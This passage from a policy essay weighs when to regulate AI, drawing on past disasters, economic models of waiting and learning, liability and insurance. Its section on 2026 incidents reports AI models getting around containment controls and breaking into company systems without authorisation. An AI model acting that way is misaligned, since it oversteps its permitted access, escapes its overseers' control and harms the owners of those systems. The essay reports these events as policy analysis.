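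Legislators responding to a disaster usually have little time to draft new laws, so they use proposals that already exist. This is a good reason to prepare AI proposals in advance, but also a reason to worry about badly designed ones, because a bill that could not pass on its merits in a quiet year may pass with little scrutiny after a catastrophe.

### When disasters do not produce rules

International rules require many governments to agree, whereas Kefauver needed only one legislature. Dramatic warnings have often failed to produce that agreement. It seems easier to reach when people can tell what caused the harm, the harm crosses borders, the main governments have similar interests, and a solution is already available. It also helps if a trusted international body can draft the text.

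| Event | What helped or hindered agreement | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Little radiation escaped and other countries suffered no harm | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Fallout crossed Europe from a known source, and a UN-linked nuclear agency could draft treaties | Two treaties within five months |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Governments had been revising their health rules since 1995 | Binding new health regulations in 2005 |
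| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | The worst contamination stayed in and around Japan | A non-binding action plan |
| Covid-19 pandemic, from 2020 | Countries competed for vaccines and disputed the origin of the virus | A treaty adopted in 2025, without the United States |

The number of deaths is a poor guide to how quickly or strictly governments respond. SARS killed fewer than 800 people and led to binding rules within two years. Covid killed millions, but the treaty that followed took more than three years to negotiate and has no direct means of enforcement. A fast response can also leave gaps. The two treaties of 1986 covered reporting nuclear accidents and helping countries that suffer one, but did not set safety standards for reactors. Governments did not adopt a convention on nuclear safety until 1994.

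Even when governments failed to agree internationally, nuclear accidents led to changes within countries. After Three Mile Island, the United States overhauled operator training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body. After Fukushima, Germany closed its oldest reactors and sped up its exit from nuclear power.

Governments began acting to protect the ozone layer before scientists reported the hole in it, though people often cite the hole as the warning that brought the world together. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Governments adopted a framework treaty in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the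 hole over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, which set limits on CFCs, followed in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

The ozone hole made action more urgent, but governments had already done a good deal based on a theory. This is probably the best counterexample to the view that politicians can act only after a disaster. Conditions were also favourable, because CFCs were a small part of the chemical business and the largest producer had an alternative. DuPont began to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes, whereas frontier AI companies have no substitute product to sell.

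A handful of famous cases is not enough to show which conditions matter most, because several of the conditions tend to occur together and historians pay more attention to warnings that led to action.

### The AI incidents of 2026

AI had warning incidents of its own in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then entered parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks the models had been given.

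On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside contractor's test environment, which was meant to be sealed off, was connected to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model took actions that nobody had authorised. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

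These incidents had several features of a focusing event. They were sudden and public, and the cause was undisputed because the developers said their models had caused them. But the damage was to computer systems, so there were no bereaved parents to write to the president. Even Delangue, whose company was the best-known victim, saw little need for new laws.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down AI systems that it judged capable of catastrophic harm. Companies that ignored a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. In mid-September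 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Two weeks later Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

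Congress had not made any of this law by late 2026, and the main American commitments were voluntary. One was the September accord with Trump. In another, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, but the European Commission could only enforce its rules on general-purpose models from 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the incidents, including whether any European organisation was affected. By 4 December it was planning formal proceedings against both companies but might delay the decision until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it had so far only requested information and assessed the replies.

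The incidents of these months may have moved policy. Republicans and Democrats jointly proposed strong powers within days, and European regulators turned to companies they might otherwise have left alone for longer. It is also too soon to call the American response a failure. By early December, only four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and Congress took about eight months to act after the elixir deaths.

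The other interpretation is that warnings get attention but little else when nobody has been hurt. Congress passed Kefauver's bill about three months after he alerted the press to thalidomide. Introducing a bill takes a politician almost no effort, but passing one means overcoming the industry's lobbyists and, in the case of AI, a president who wanted to leave AI companies largely free of regulation.

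Some of the apparent response would probably have happened anyway. In June, before any of the disclosures, Moran had introduced another bill, which would make developers report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). The Commission's new powers followed a timetable that legislators had set years earlier. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September, but people with knowledge of the talks said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

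The second reading fits the American evidence better so far. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had attention and plenty of proposals but lacked the political will to choose one. The number of proposals may have been a problem, because reformers were divided in 2026 between shutdown powers, incident reports, liability and safety tests, whereas in 1962 they could unite behind a single bill. Europe went further because the Commission could use an existing law and did not need a new majority.

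Even that law may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The FDA was in a similar position in 1937, when it could seize a lethal medicine only because the manufacturer had put the wrong word on the label.

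## When waiting to regulate is the better choice

Politics and procedure cause much of the delay in regulating new technology, but even a delay that happens for bad reasons can help. A government that waits can write its rule with more evidence, and it may find that it doesn't need one. Economists have studied when these benefits outweigh the harm done in the meantime. Their answers depend mainly on which mistakes a government can undo and how it discovers them.

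### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a company can build a factory for $100 million, which it cannot recover once spent. In a year it will learn whether the factory is worth $150 million or $60 million, which are equally likely. If it builds today, its expected profit is $5 million, because the factory's expected value is $105 million. If it waits, it will build only if the factory is worth $150 million, so its expected profit is $25 million, ignoring interest and a year's lost sales. The option to wait is therefore worth $20 million.

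In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) uses this idea to argue against passing AI bills. A regulator also holds an option, because it can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it knows more. A new rule reduces that flexibility, and Rinehart wants legislators to take the loss into account. He therefore thinks waiting is often the best response to a widening pacing problem. He adds that waiting would not leave AI lawless, since more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents already bear on it. To critics who say AI is too dangerous for this approach, he replies that regulators already have strong tools, that the federal government and not the states should handle speculative risks, and that detection matters more than prevention for existential risk.

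The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* gave the White House's science office similar advice, calling it "strategic forbearance". Agencies would apply general laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI, and gather evidence before imposing costs that nobody can recover.

The option to regulate later is worth having only if the government can use it when needed. The company in the example can start building on the day the good news arrives, but OSHA took almost eight years on average to produce a workplace safety standard. LawAI, a think tank that works on law and AI, accounts for this problem in a 2026 essay on what it calls "radical optionality". LawAI also wants governments to avoid overregulation in the short term, but says they should meanwhile build the institutions, information channels and legal powers they would need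 to respond. Much of that requires new legislation, so LawAI's proposal demands more of a legislature than Rinehart's does.

### When neither the law nor the damage is easy to undo

Rinehart's argument is about the flexibility a government loses by passing a law, but a government can also lose flexibility by letting a technology spread. Environmental economists have studied this problem for decades, because pollution can last as long as the equipment firms buy to prevent it.

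Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility that affect when to adopt a policy. The sunk costs a policy imposes, such as spending on scrubbers for power stations, are a reason to wait, while lasting environmental damage is a reason to act early.

Pindyck gives an example in which a policy costs $2 billion and stops a pollutant from being emitted at 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, the government will learn whether that figure has fallen to $10 or risen to $30, which are equally likely. The policy is worth its cost only if the figure is above $16. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting the policy now, because it would prevent damage with a present value of $2.5 billion.

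Waiting is slightly better, by about $87 million. A government that waits has only a 50% chance of having to pay the $2 billion, and would pay it ten years later, when it counts for less. This saves $1.33 billion on average. The extra pollution costs $1.24 billion, of which $0.82 billion comes from emissions during the ten years and $0.42 billion from later emissions if the damage per ton falls and the government never acts.

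In that calculation, 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year. If only 1% does, the damage lasts longer and the cost of waiting rises to $1.49 billion. The government should then act at once, even though the policy and its price are the same.

More uncertainty about the damage per ton makes waiting more attractive, even if the average stays the same. When Pindyck changed the two possible values to $0 and $40, waiting was worth about $500 million more than acting immediately. The government would adopt the policy at $40 in any case, so the decision to wait depends on how much it would regret paying for a policy that turned out to be useless, not on how bad the worse outcome is. This result depends on the government being able to act effectively after it learns that the damage is high.

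The economist Charles Sims notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best timing more than irreversible damage does. That supports Rinehart, at least for ordinary pollution. But recent AI laws have been fairly easy to change before they took full effect, as when the EU and Colorado postponed theirs. Some AI releases are also easier to reverse than others. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) people have already downloaded. Option value can therefore favour delaying either the law or the technology.

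### Learning by doing

Delay is also useful only if the government learns something from it. In 2023, AI researchers and executives called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, partly to give people time to study the risks. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, tested this reasoning with a simple model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) and concluded that a government may learn more by speeding up adoption.

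The model has two periods. In each period, full adoption of AI brings society a benefit *b*. With probability *μ*, AI is harmful, and full adoption also does damage *d* in each period. Partial adoption reduces the benefit and the damage in proportion. The damage is larger than the benefit, so a government that knew AI was harmful would not adopt it. The discount factor *δ* is how much a benefit in the second period counts relative to the same benefit in the first.

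Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and *δ* is 0.9. Harmless AI is then worth 1 per period, while harmful AI causes society a net loss of 3.

Gans assumes learning by doing, where people find out whether a technology is harmful by using it at scale. The more widely they adopt harmful AI in the first period, the more likely the harm is to show. If they adopt it fully, the government knows for certain by the start of the second period whether AI is harmful.

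| What the government can do | Adopt fully if *μ* is below | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot learn | *b*/*d* | 25% |
| Learns by doing and can reverse adoption | (1+*δ*)*b*/(*d*+*δb*) | 39% |
| Learns by doing but cannot reverse adoption | *b*/((1+*δ*)*d*−*δb*) | 15% |

A government that cannot learn faces the same gamble in both periods. If it adopts the technology, it gains 1 for certain and loses 4 with probability *μ*, so the expected value of adoption is 1 − 4*μ* per period, which is positive when *μ* is below 25%.

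If the government can learn from adoption and reverse it, adopting AI may be worthwhile even when the expected value in the first period is negative. Suppose the probability of harm is 30%. Full adoption then has an expected value of −0.2 in the first period, but it shows the government whether AI is harmful. With a probability of 70% it is harmless, and society gains another 1, discounted to 0.9. Otherwise the government withdraws AI and society loses nothing more. The second period is therefore worth 0.63, and the whole plan is worth 0.43. For a probability of harm *μ*, the plan is worth (1 − 4*μ*) + 0.9(1 − *μ*), or 1.9 − 4.9*μ*, which falls to zero when *μ* is 39%. The January 2024 draft prints the denominator of this threshold as *d* − *δb*, which would give 61%, but Gans's calculation in the same proof leads to *d* + *δb*.

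If adoption is irreversible, the government has to decide whether the last small part of the economy should adopt AI too. Adopting there brings an expected first-period gain of 1 − 4*μ* per unit of adoption, where *μ* is the probability that AI is harmful. If that part holds back and AI is harmful, use elsewhere will almost certainly reveal the harm, and the part that held back will avoid a net loss of 3 in the second period. Holding back is therefore worth 0.9 × 3*μ*, or 2.7*μ*. The two values are equal when 1 = 6.7*μ*, which puts *μ* at about 15%. Above that probability, the government should hold some adoption back even if it expects AI to do more good than harm.

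Irreversibility does not always favour caution in this model. A government that would be slightly too pessimistic to adopt AI if it could not learn more may still gain from adopting it in part, because what it learns may make it confident enough to adopt the rest. It accepts the risk that part of the economy could be stuck with a harmful technology.

Reversibility also depends partly on policy. Gans points to research on nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactors and the industry then struggled to switch. He suggests funding approaches to AI that the market neglects, so that a regulator who discovers a flaw in one kind has another to turn to. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a newspaper-style piece, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments that can expose harms while people can still limit the damage.

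The model has one government and no competing firms. Gans acknowledges that countries can learn from each other's experience, which is an advantage for a government that waits. But if every country relies on the others to go first, they will learn too little.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), assume learning by waiting, meaning that people can find out whether a technology is harmful through time and research, without using it more widely. They consider this reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before most of the economy has adopted it.

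In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a "disaster", meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot go back. The chance of a disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without one therefore makes society a little more confident that it will never come, even if hardly anyone is using the technology.

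A sector should switch to the new technology when its yearly gain from doing so exceeds its expected loss. The expected loss depends on the probability that disaster strikes at that moment, the probability that the sector cannot switch back, and the size of the lasting damage. Over time, the gain grows and disaster comes to seem less likely, so the safest sectors switch first and the most dangerous last. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly sure the technology is safe.

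Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with numbers chosen for AI. They assume a 20% initial probability that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. Half the sectors using AI would be unable to switch back to the old technology, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. On these assumptions, the probability of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. If AI improves by 2.6% a year and the old technology by 2%, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

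If AI improves by 3.8% a year instead, the best plan takes almost 60 years. The technology should spread more slowly when it improves faster, for two reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth would make a disaster worse. Faster growth also places more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

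This result holds only if the damage would exceed the technology's output. When the damage is smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption, although adoption should still be gradual. The 40- and 60-year figures also depend on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that AI starts out no better than the technology it replaces, which leaves early adopters with almost nothing to gain. The mathematics also requires AI's growth rate to stay below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example. That excludes the explosive growth some people expect from advanced AI.

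Rinehart wants to delay regulation so that governments can learn first. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the chance to learn by waiting is instead a reason to slow the adoption of AI, and so to regulate early. Without regulation, companies adopt too soon because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt AI for the wrong uses first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

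### How the kind of learning changes the answer

In Gans's model, the way a government learns whether AI is harmful can change the best policy from adopting at once to waiting, even if the benefits, the damage and the probability of harm stay the same. Suppose the probability of harm is 30% and adoption is reversible. If the government can learn only by adopting AI, waiting teaches it nothing. A government that waited would never adopt, and would give up the 0.43 that adopting at once is worth. If a laboratory could tell for certain whether AI is harmful, the government could wait one period and adopt only harmless AI. That plan is worth 0.63, because it avoids the expected loss of 0.2 in the first period.

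Real laboratories are less reliable than that. With these numbers, waiting is better than a full trial in the real world only if the laboratory detects harmful AI at least about 75% of the time. If adoption is irreversible, waiting can be better even with a much less reliable laboratory. Suppose the probability of harm is 20%, so AI looks worthwhile, and the government can learn only from the laboratory. Waiting is then better than full adoption if the laboratory detects harmful AI more than 37% of the time.

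Gans compares the two kinds of learning more generally, using a government that cannot learn as the baseline. In the table, an optimist expects AI to do more good than harm, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| How the government learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, and some pessimists should speed up |
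| By waiting | No change at first | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists should not change |

Both kinds of learning make an optimist more cautious when adoption is irreversible. Gans's case for speed is therefore strongest for uses of AI that a government could stop later. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his study, adds that the proposed pause makes sense as a way to learn only if people can learn during it.

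Whether it is better to wait before regulating AI depends on the harm. Testing before release works well when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as outside, which is roughly true of medicines and building materials. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Gans mentions AI in education, which might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but could also give them new ways to learn. Laboratory tests can't show how a whole school system will adapt. A new social media algorithm might also seem harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour once millions use it.

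Dangerous capabilities are easier to find in advance. During a test in 2026, before releasing its models, OpenAI discovered what they could do to another company's computers. This fits Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that learning doesn't require wide adoption. However, the test itself did the damage, so learning in a laboratory is not always safe.

Regulators can also use intermediate methods such as beta testing, in which a limited group tries an AI system before its general release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a controlled trial, and then use the results of any trial to approve the system or withdraw it. They find that a tax on expected harm works less well, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot see what each of them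 believes.

### A speed limit that adapts

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, also economists at MIT, combine both kinds of learning in one model. A company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time. The two can interact, because a side effect of widespread use may take years to become visible. Scaling up is irreversible, so the company can stop but cannot go back.

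The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, and revises later caps as it learns more. The caps can rise or stay the same but never fall, because the technology cannot be scaled back. The company faces no tax or penalty below the cap, but it may not exceed it.

To choose the caps, the regulator asks how quickly it would scale up the technology if it ran the company itself, knowing only what it knows as a regulator. If it is optimistic about the technology, or can learn little by waiting, the caps may be so high that they hardly limit the company. If it sees a serious risk of irreversible harm and expects to learn a lot soon, the caps will start low.

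Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy. The first concerns a regulator that doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what the company wants. Every policy has a worst case, which is the combination of these two unknowns that is worst for society. The adaptive speed limit's expected result for society in its worst case is at least as good as any other policy's in its own.

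The second theorem concerns whether a regulator will stick to its policy. A government might announce a strict rule today and find next year that another rule would serve it better. Companies that expect this will not take the announcement seriously. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

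The first theorem holds because the company is keener on the technology than society is. It may gain more than others if the technology succeeds, or bear less of the harm if it fails. If even this company chooses to stop below the cap, it has probably learned something that would make society want to stop too. A tax below the cap could distort that decision. Above the cap, the regulator no longer relies on the company's judgement.

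The regulator may know less than the company, but the theorems require both to start with the same estimate of the danger. To calculate the caps, the regulator must also understand how its own knowledge will grow as the technology scales up and time passes. It must be able to measure how far the technology has advanced and enforce an absolute limit. METR's difficulty in measuring the strongest models suggests that regulators would struggle even to measure progress. Koh and Sanguanmoo also model only one company, so their results do not cover a rival that ignores the limit or a country that refuses to set one.

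*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) identifies a danger in learning from the absence of bad news. If a technology's harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic or a market crash, each uneventful year makes a developer slightly more confident. The developer may always be just confident enough to continue when society would prefer to stop. In the worst case, a simple tax on development cannot prevent this and the losses have no upper limit, but a firm cap does prevent it. This is a serious problem for reactive regulation, because a government that waits for visible harm also treats a quiet period as reassurance.

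In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call for an AI pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They thought the world might still be some distance from needing any policy action. They wrote this seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

### When reactive regulation works best

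Taken together, these models support reactive regulation when harm appears early and is visible, small and reversible, and when the regulator can act on it.

Harm appears early if people notice it before they come to depend on the technology. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people within weeks of going on sale in 1937. Removing it from sale could not reverse the deaths, but it prevented more. By the time the climate effects of cars became clear, people depended on cars too much to remove them. When harm takes that long to appear, years without visible harm are weak evidence that a technology is safe.

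Waiting is less valuable when a government is less able to discover harm or to act on it. The 39% threshold in Gans's example holds only if the government always discovers harmful AI and always manages to withdraw it. If it discovers the harm 70% of the time and succeeds in withdrawing AI in 70% of those cases, it prevents the second-period loss only about half the time, and full adoption beats no adoption only if the probability of harm is below 30%. If it can never withdraw AI, the threshold returns to 25%, as if it had learned nothing. Rinehart's preference for detection over prevention therefore depends on what a government can do once it has detected harm.

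The size of the harm matters just as much. If *d* is 40 instead of 4, a government that can always detect and reverse the harm should still take the gamble only when the probability of harm is below about 5%. Even that calculation assumes a second period when people can use what they have learned, and there would be no such period after human extinction.

Liability can provide some of the power to act, but a regulator usually also needs its own authority to take a product off the market. The FDA nearly lacked that authority in 1937.

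The right time to regulate can differ between uses of AI, even when they rely on the same model. If a shop's chatbot gives customers wrong information about refunds, they soon complain, the losses are small, and the shop can switch the chatbot off. Consumer protection agencies already have the powers to deal with it. The danger from a model that can break into computer systems may also become clear early, as it did with OpenAI's, but no regulator can recall the model if its developer has already published the weights.

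## Correcting harm afterwards through courts, insurers and accident investigators

Liability makes a company pay only after it has done harm. It can still prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to take care.

### How the threat of a lawsuit prevents harm

Suppose a chemical plant has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would do $100 million of damage to its neighbours. A safety system costing $1 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%, preventing $1.5 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth having. An owner who has to pay for all the damage would save that amount by installing the system, and no official needs to work out what equipment the plant should have.

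*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) compares the two main legal rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes. Under the negligence rule, which is more common, it pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. Either rule gives the plant's owner a reason to install the system. But under negligence a careful owner pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may build too many plants. Courts mostly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. American courts have not yet settled whether developing frontier AI is one of them.

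Both rules work best when the company can pay. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay "judgment-proof", and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how such a company behaves. Suppose the plant's owner has only $30 million in assets. The owner cannot lose more than that, so the safety system reduces its expected loss by just $450,000 a year, and the owner will not spend $1 million on it. Under strict liability, the owner would need about $67 million in assets before the system paid for itself. Under negligence, $50 million would be enough, because a careful owner escapes liability altogether.

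A company in this position may also take on projects it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

Rich companies can be careless too if they expect to escape a lawsuit. If the plant's neighbours would sue only half the time, an owner who could pay the full $100 million would expect to save only $750,000 from the safety system, and would not buy it. Shavell shows that courts can correct for this by raising the damages, doubling them if injurers pay only half the time. He thinks a company that dumps toxic waste at night should pay extra for this reason, but a company whose accidents everyone notices should not, because the extra damages would make it too cautious. Doubling the damages does not further deter an owner who could not pay the original sum.

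### Courts compared with regulators

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors for deciding when a society should rely on liability and when it should set safety rules.

Liability leaves decisions about safety to the people who run the activity, which is an advantage when they understand the risk better than the government does. No regulator could know whether a particular tree in someone's garden is likely to fall on the neighbour's garage. But a health agency may understand a carcinogen better than the factory that uses it. AI developers usually know more than governments about what their models can do, although intelligence agencies may know more about who would misuse them.

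The second and third factors are whether the injurer could pay for the harm and whether anyone would sue. Victims of pollution often do not sue because they cannot trace it to a source, the illness appears decades later, or each person's loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The last factor is administrative cost, which tends to favour liability because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while a regulator has to check careful companies as well as careless ones.

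Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives a numerical example of how the first three factors interact. Each person might cause an accident, and knows how much harm it would do, from $10,000 to $100,000. The regulator knows only the average, $55,000, so it has to require the same amount of care from everyone. Without liability, the best rule makes each person spend about $86 on precautions, which is too much for people who pose less than the average risk and too little for the rest.

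| Each person's assets | Chance that victims sue | Better policy if used alone | Best required spending if people are also liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86 |

In the first two cases, combining regulation with liability works best. The regulator can set a fairly low minimum because the threat of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous people exceed it. In the third case the threat is too weak to make anyone exceed the minimum, so liability adds nothing. Shavell points out that many risky activities are in practice subject to both, and that a company can usually still be liable after obeying every safety rule.

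For AI, this reasoning supports liability for everyday harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice, and regulation for disasters that a developer could never pay for. Regulation would still be difficult, because Shavell assumes that the regulator knows the average risk, and nobody has a comparable figure for frontier AI.

### Why Gans prefers liability to bans

Joshua Gans, whose model of learning by doing can favour rapid adoption, has also compared liability with bans. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024, revised January 2025) models two competing versions of a technology, either of which may turn out to be harmful. People learn whether a version is harmful by using it. Scientists choose which version to work on, and each success improves that version by one step.

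Gans assumes that the harm, if any, is at least as large as the benefit of one step but no larger than the benefit of two. Suppose each step is worth 1 and the harm is 1.5. Using a harmful version then causes a net loss of 0.5 after one step but a net gain of 0.5 after two. It can therefore make sense to continue research on a technology that people already know is harmful.

Once one version of a technology has proved harmful, Gans considers four responses. A ban on further research does worst, because companies keep using the harmful version and nobody improves it. A ban on using the harmful version prevents the harm but removes any reward for improving it. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as that ban, since companies can return to the harmful version if it improves enough to be worth the tax. Liability does at least as well as the tax, because in Gans's model the government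 taxes only a version it knows is harmful, whereas the threat of liability also makes companies consider harm the other version might yet cause.

Gans concludes that governments should be cautious about heavy-handed early restrictions on AI. But his ranking depends heavily on how large he assumes the harm to be. If the harm were 3 instead of 1.5, the harmful version would still cause a net loss of 1 after two steps. Gans accepts that harm on this scale strengthens the case for a ban.

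The same assumption may make liability look more reliable than it is. Gans allows for companies that cannot pay in full by capping what they owe at the value the technology creates. But because the harm is never more than two steps' worth, that value always covers at least half of it. A developer responsible for an AI catastrophe might be able to pay for only a tiny fraction of the harm.

Gans calls the bans early because they come before the next round of research, but the government imposes them only after discovering the harm. He sets aside bans on a technology that has not yet shown any harm. His results are therefore a good argument for liability over some reactive bans, but much weaker evidence against anticipatory regulation.

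### What insurers can add

Compulsory insurance can make up for a company's lack of money. Suppose the law made the owner of the chemical plant insure against the full $100 million. A fair premium would be $2 million a year without the safety system and $500,000 with it, so spending $1 million on the system would save the owner $1.5 million in premiums. The owner would not buy this policy voluntarily, because without the safety system it would pay $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $600,000. Seven-tenths of that premium would cover damage that the owner could not have paid for.

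An insurer can base premiums only on the care it can observe. It can easily check that a safety system exists, but Shavell notes that it may struggle to tell how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. If premiums do not reflect how careful a company is, insurance can make the company less careful because the insurer will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Compulsory cover has worked in at least one industry. The economist Judson Boomhower found that contamination fell after Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds against environmental damage. Some small producers, often those with poor environmental records, left the business.

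*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers whether insurers could do the same for frontier AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so has an interest in the answer, but presents evidence on both sides. Some insurers have audited their customers, spread good practice and paid for safety research. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Other insurers have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

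Trout thinks insurers can help most with rare, large accidents that harm outsiders. Customers have less reason to punish a company for such accidents, and managers who stay for only a few years can easily neglect the risk. Current policies leave these accidents largely uncovered, and almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout therefore proposes that the law require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. A company could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer.

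Trout estimates that commercial insurers will cover a single company for no more than about $20 billion. Trout concludes that giants such as Microsoft and Alphabet could pay a bill of that size themselves, but that most AI startups probably could not. Some of those startups have since grown much larger. Trout put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion in 2025, and Fortune reported that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though it still made an operating loss.

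But insurers will pay at most $20 billion, and AI could do much more damage than that. Covid-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars. If an AI model helped someone start a comparable pandemic, no developer could compensate the victims. Trout accepts that existential risks are uninsurable, but hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes will also reduce existential risks. That is plausible when the same failure could cause either, such as a model escaping its developer's control, but insurers would have no financial reason to guard against a danger that could only be existential.

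### How nuclear power dealt with the limit

Trout notes that in the 1950s, insurers and power companies made it clear they would not go ahead with nuclear power in the United States unless the government shared the risk. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which caps what the industry must pay for an accident. Today the owner of a large nuclear plant has to buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

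The shared fund gives each owner a financial reason to care how safely the others operate. However, the cap also makes the whole industry judgment-proof by law, since it owes no compensation for damage above $16 billion. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, because without it power companies would have to buy more insurance or build fewer reactors.

Removing the cap would not solve the problem. Japan had no cap at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, so the plant's owner, Tepco, was liable for all the damage. But the law required it to have only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for the site. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and Tepco survived only because the government provided the money and took control of the company. Both countries require a licence before a reactor can operate, rather than relying on liability to keep reactors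 safe.

### Punitive damages for near misses

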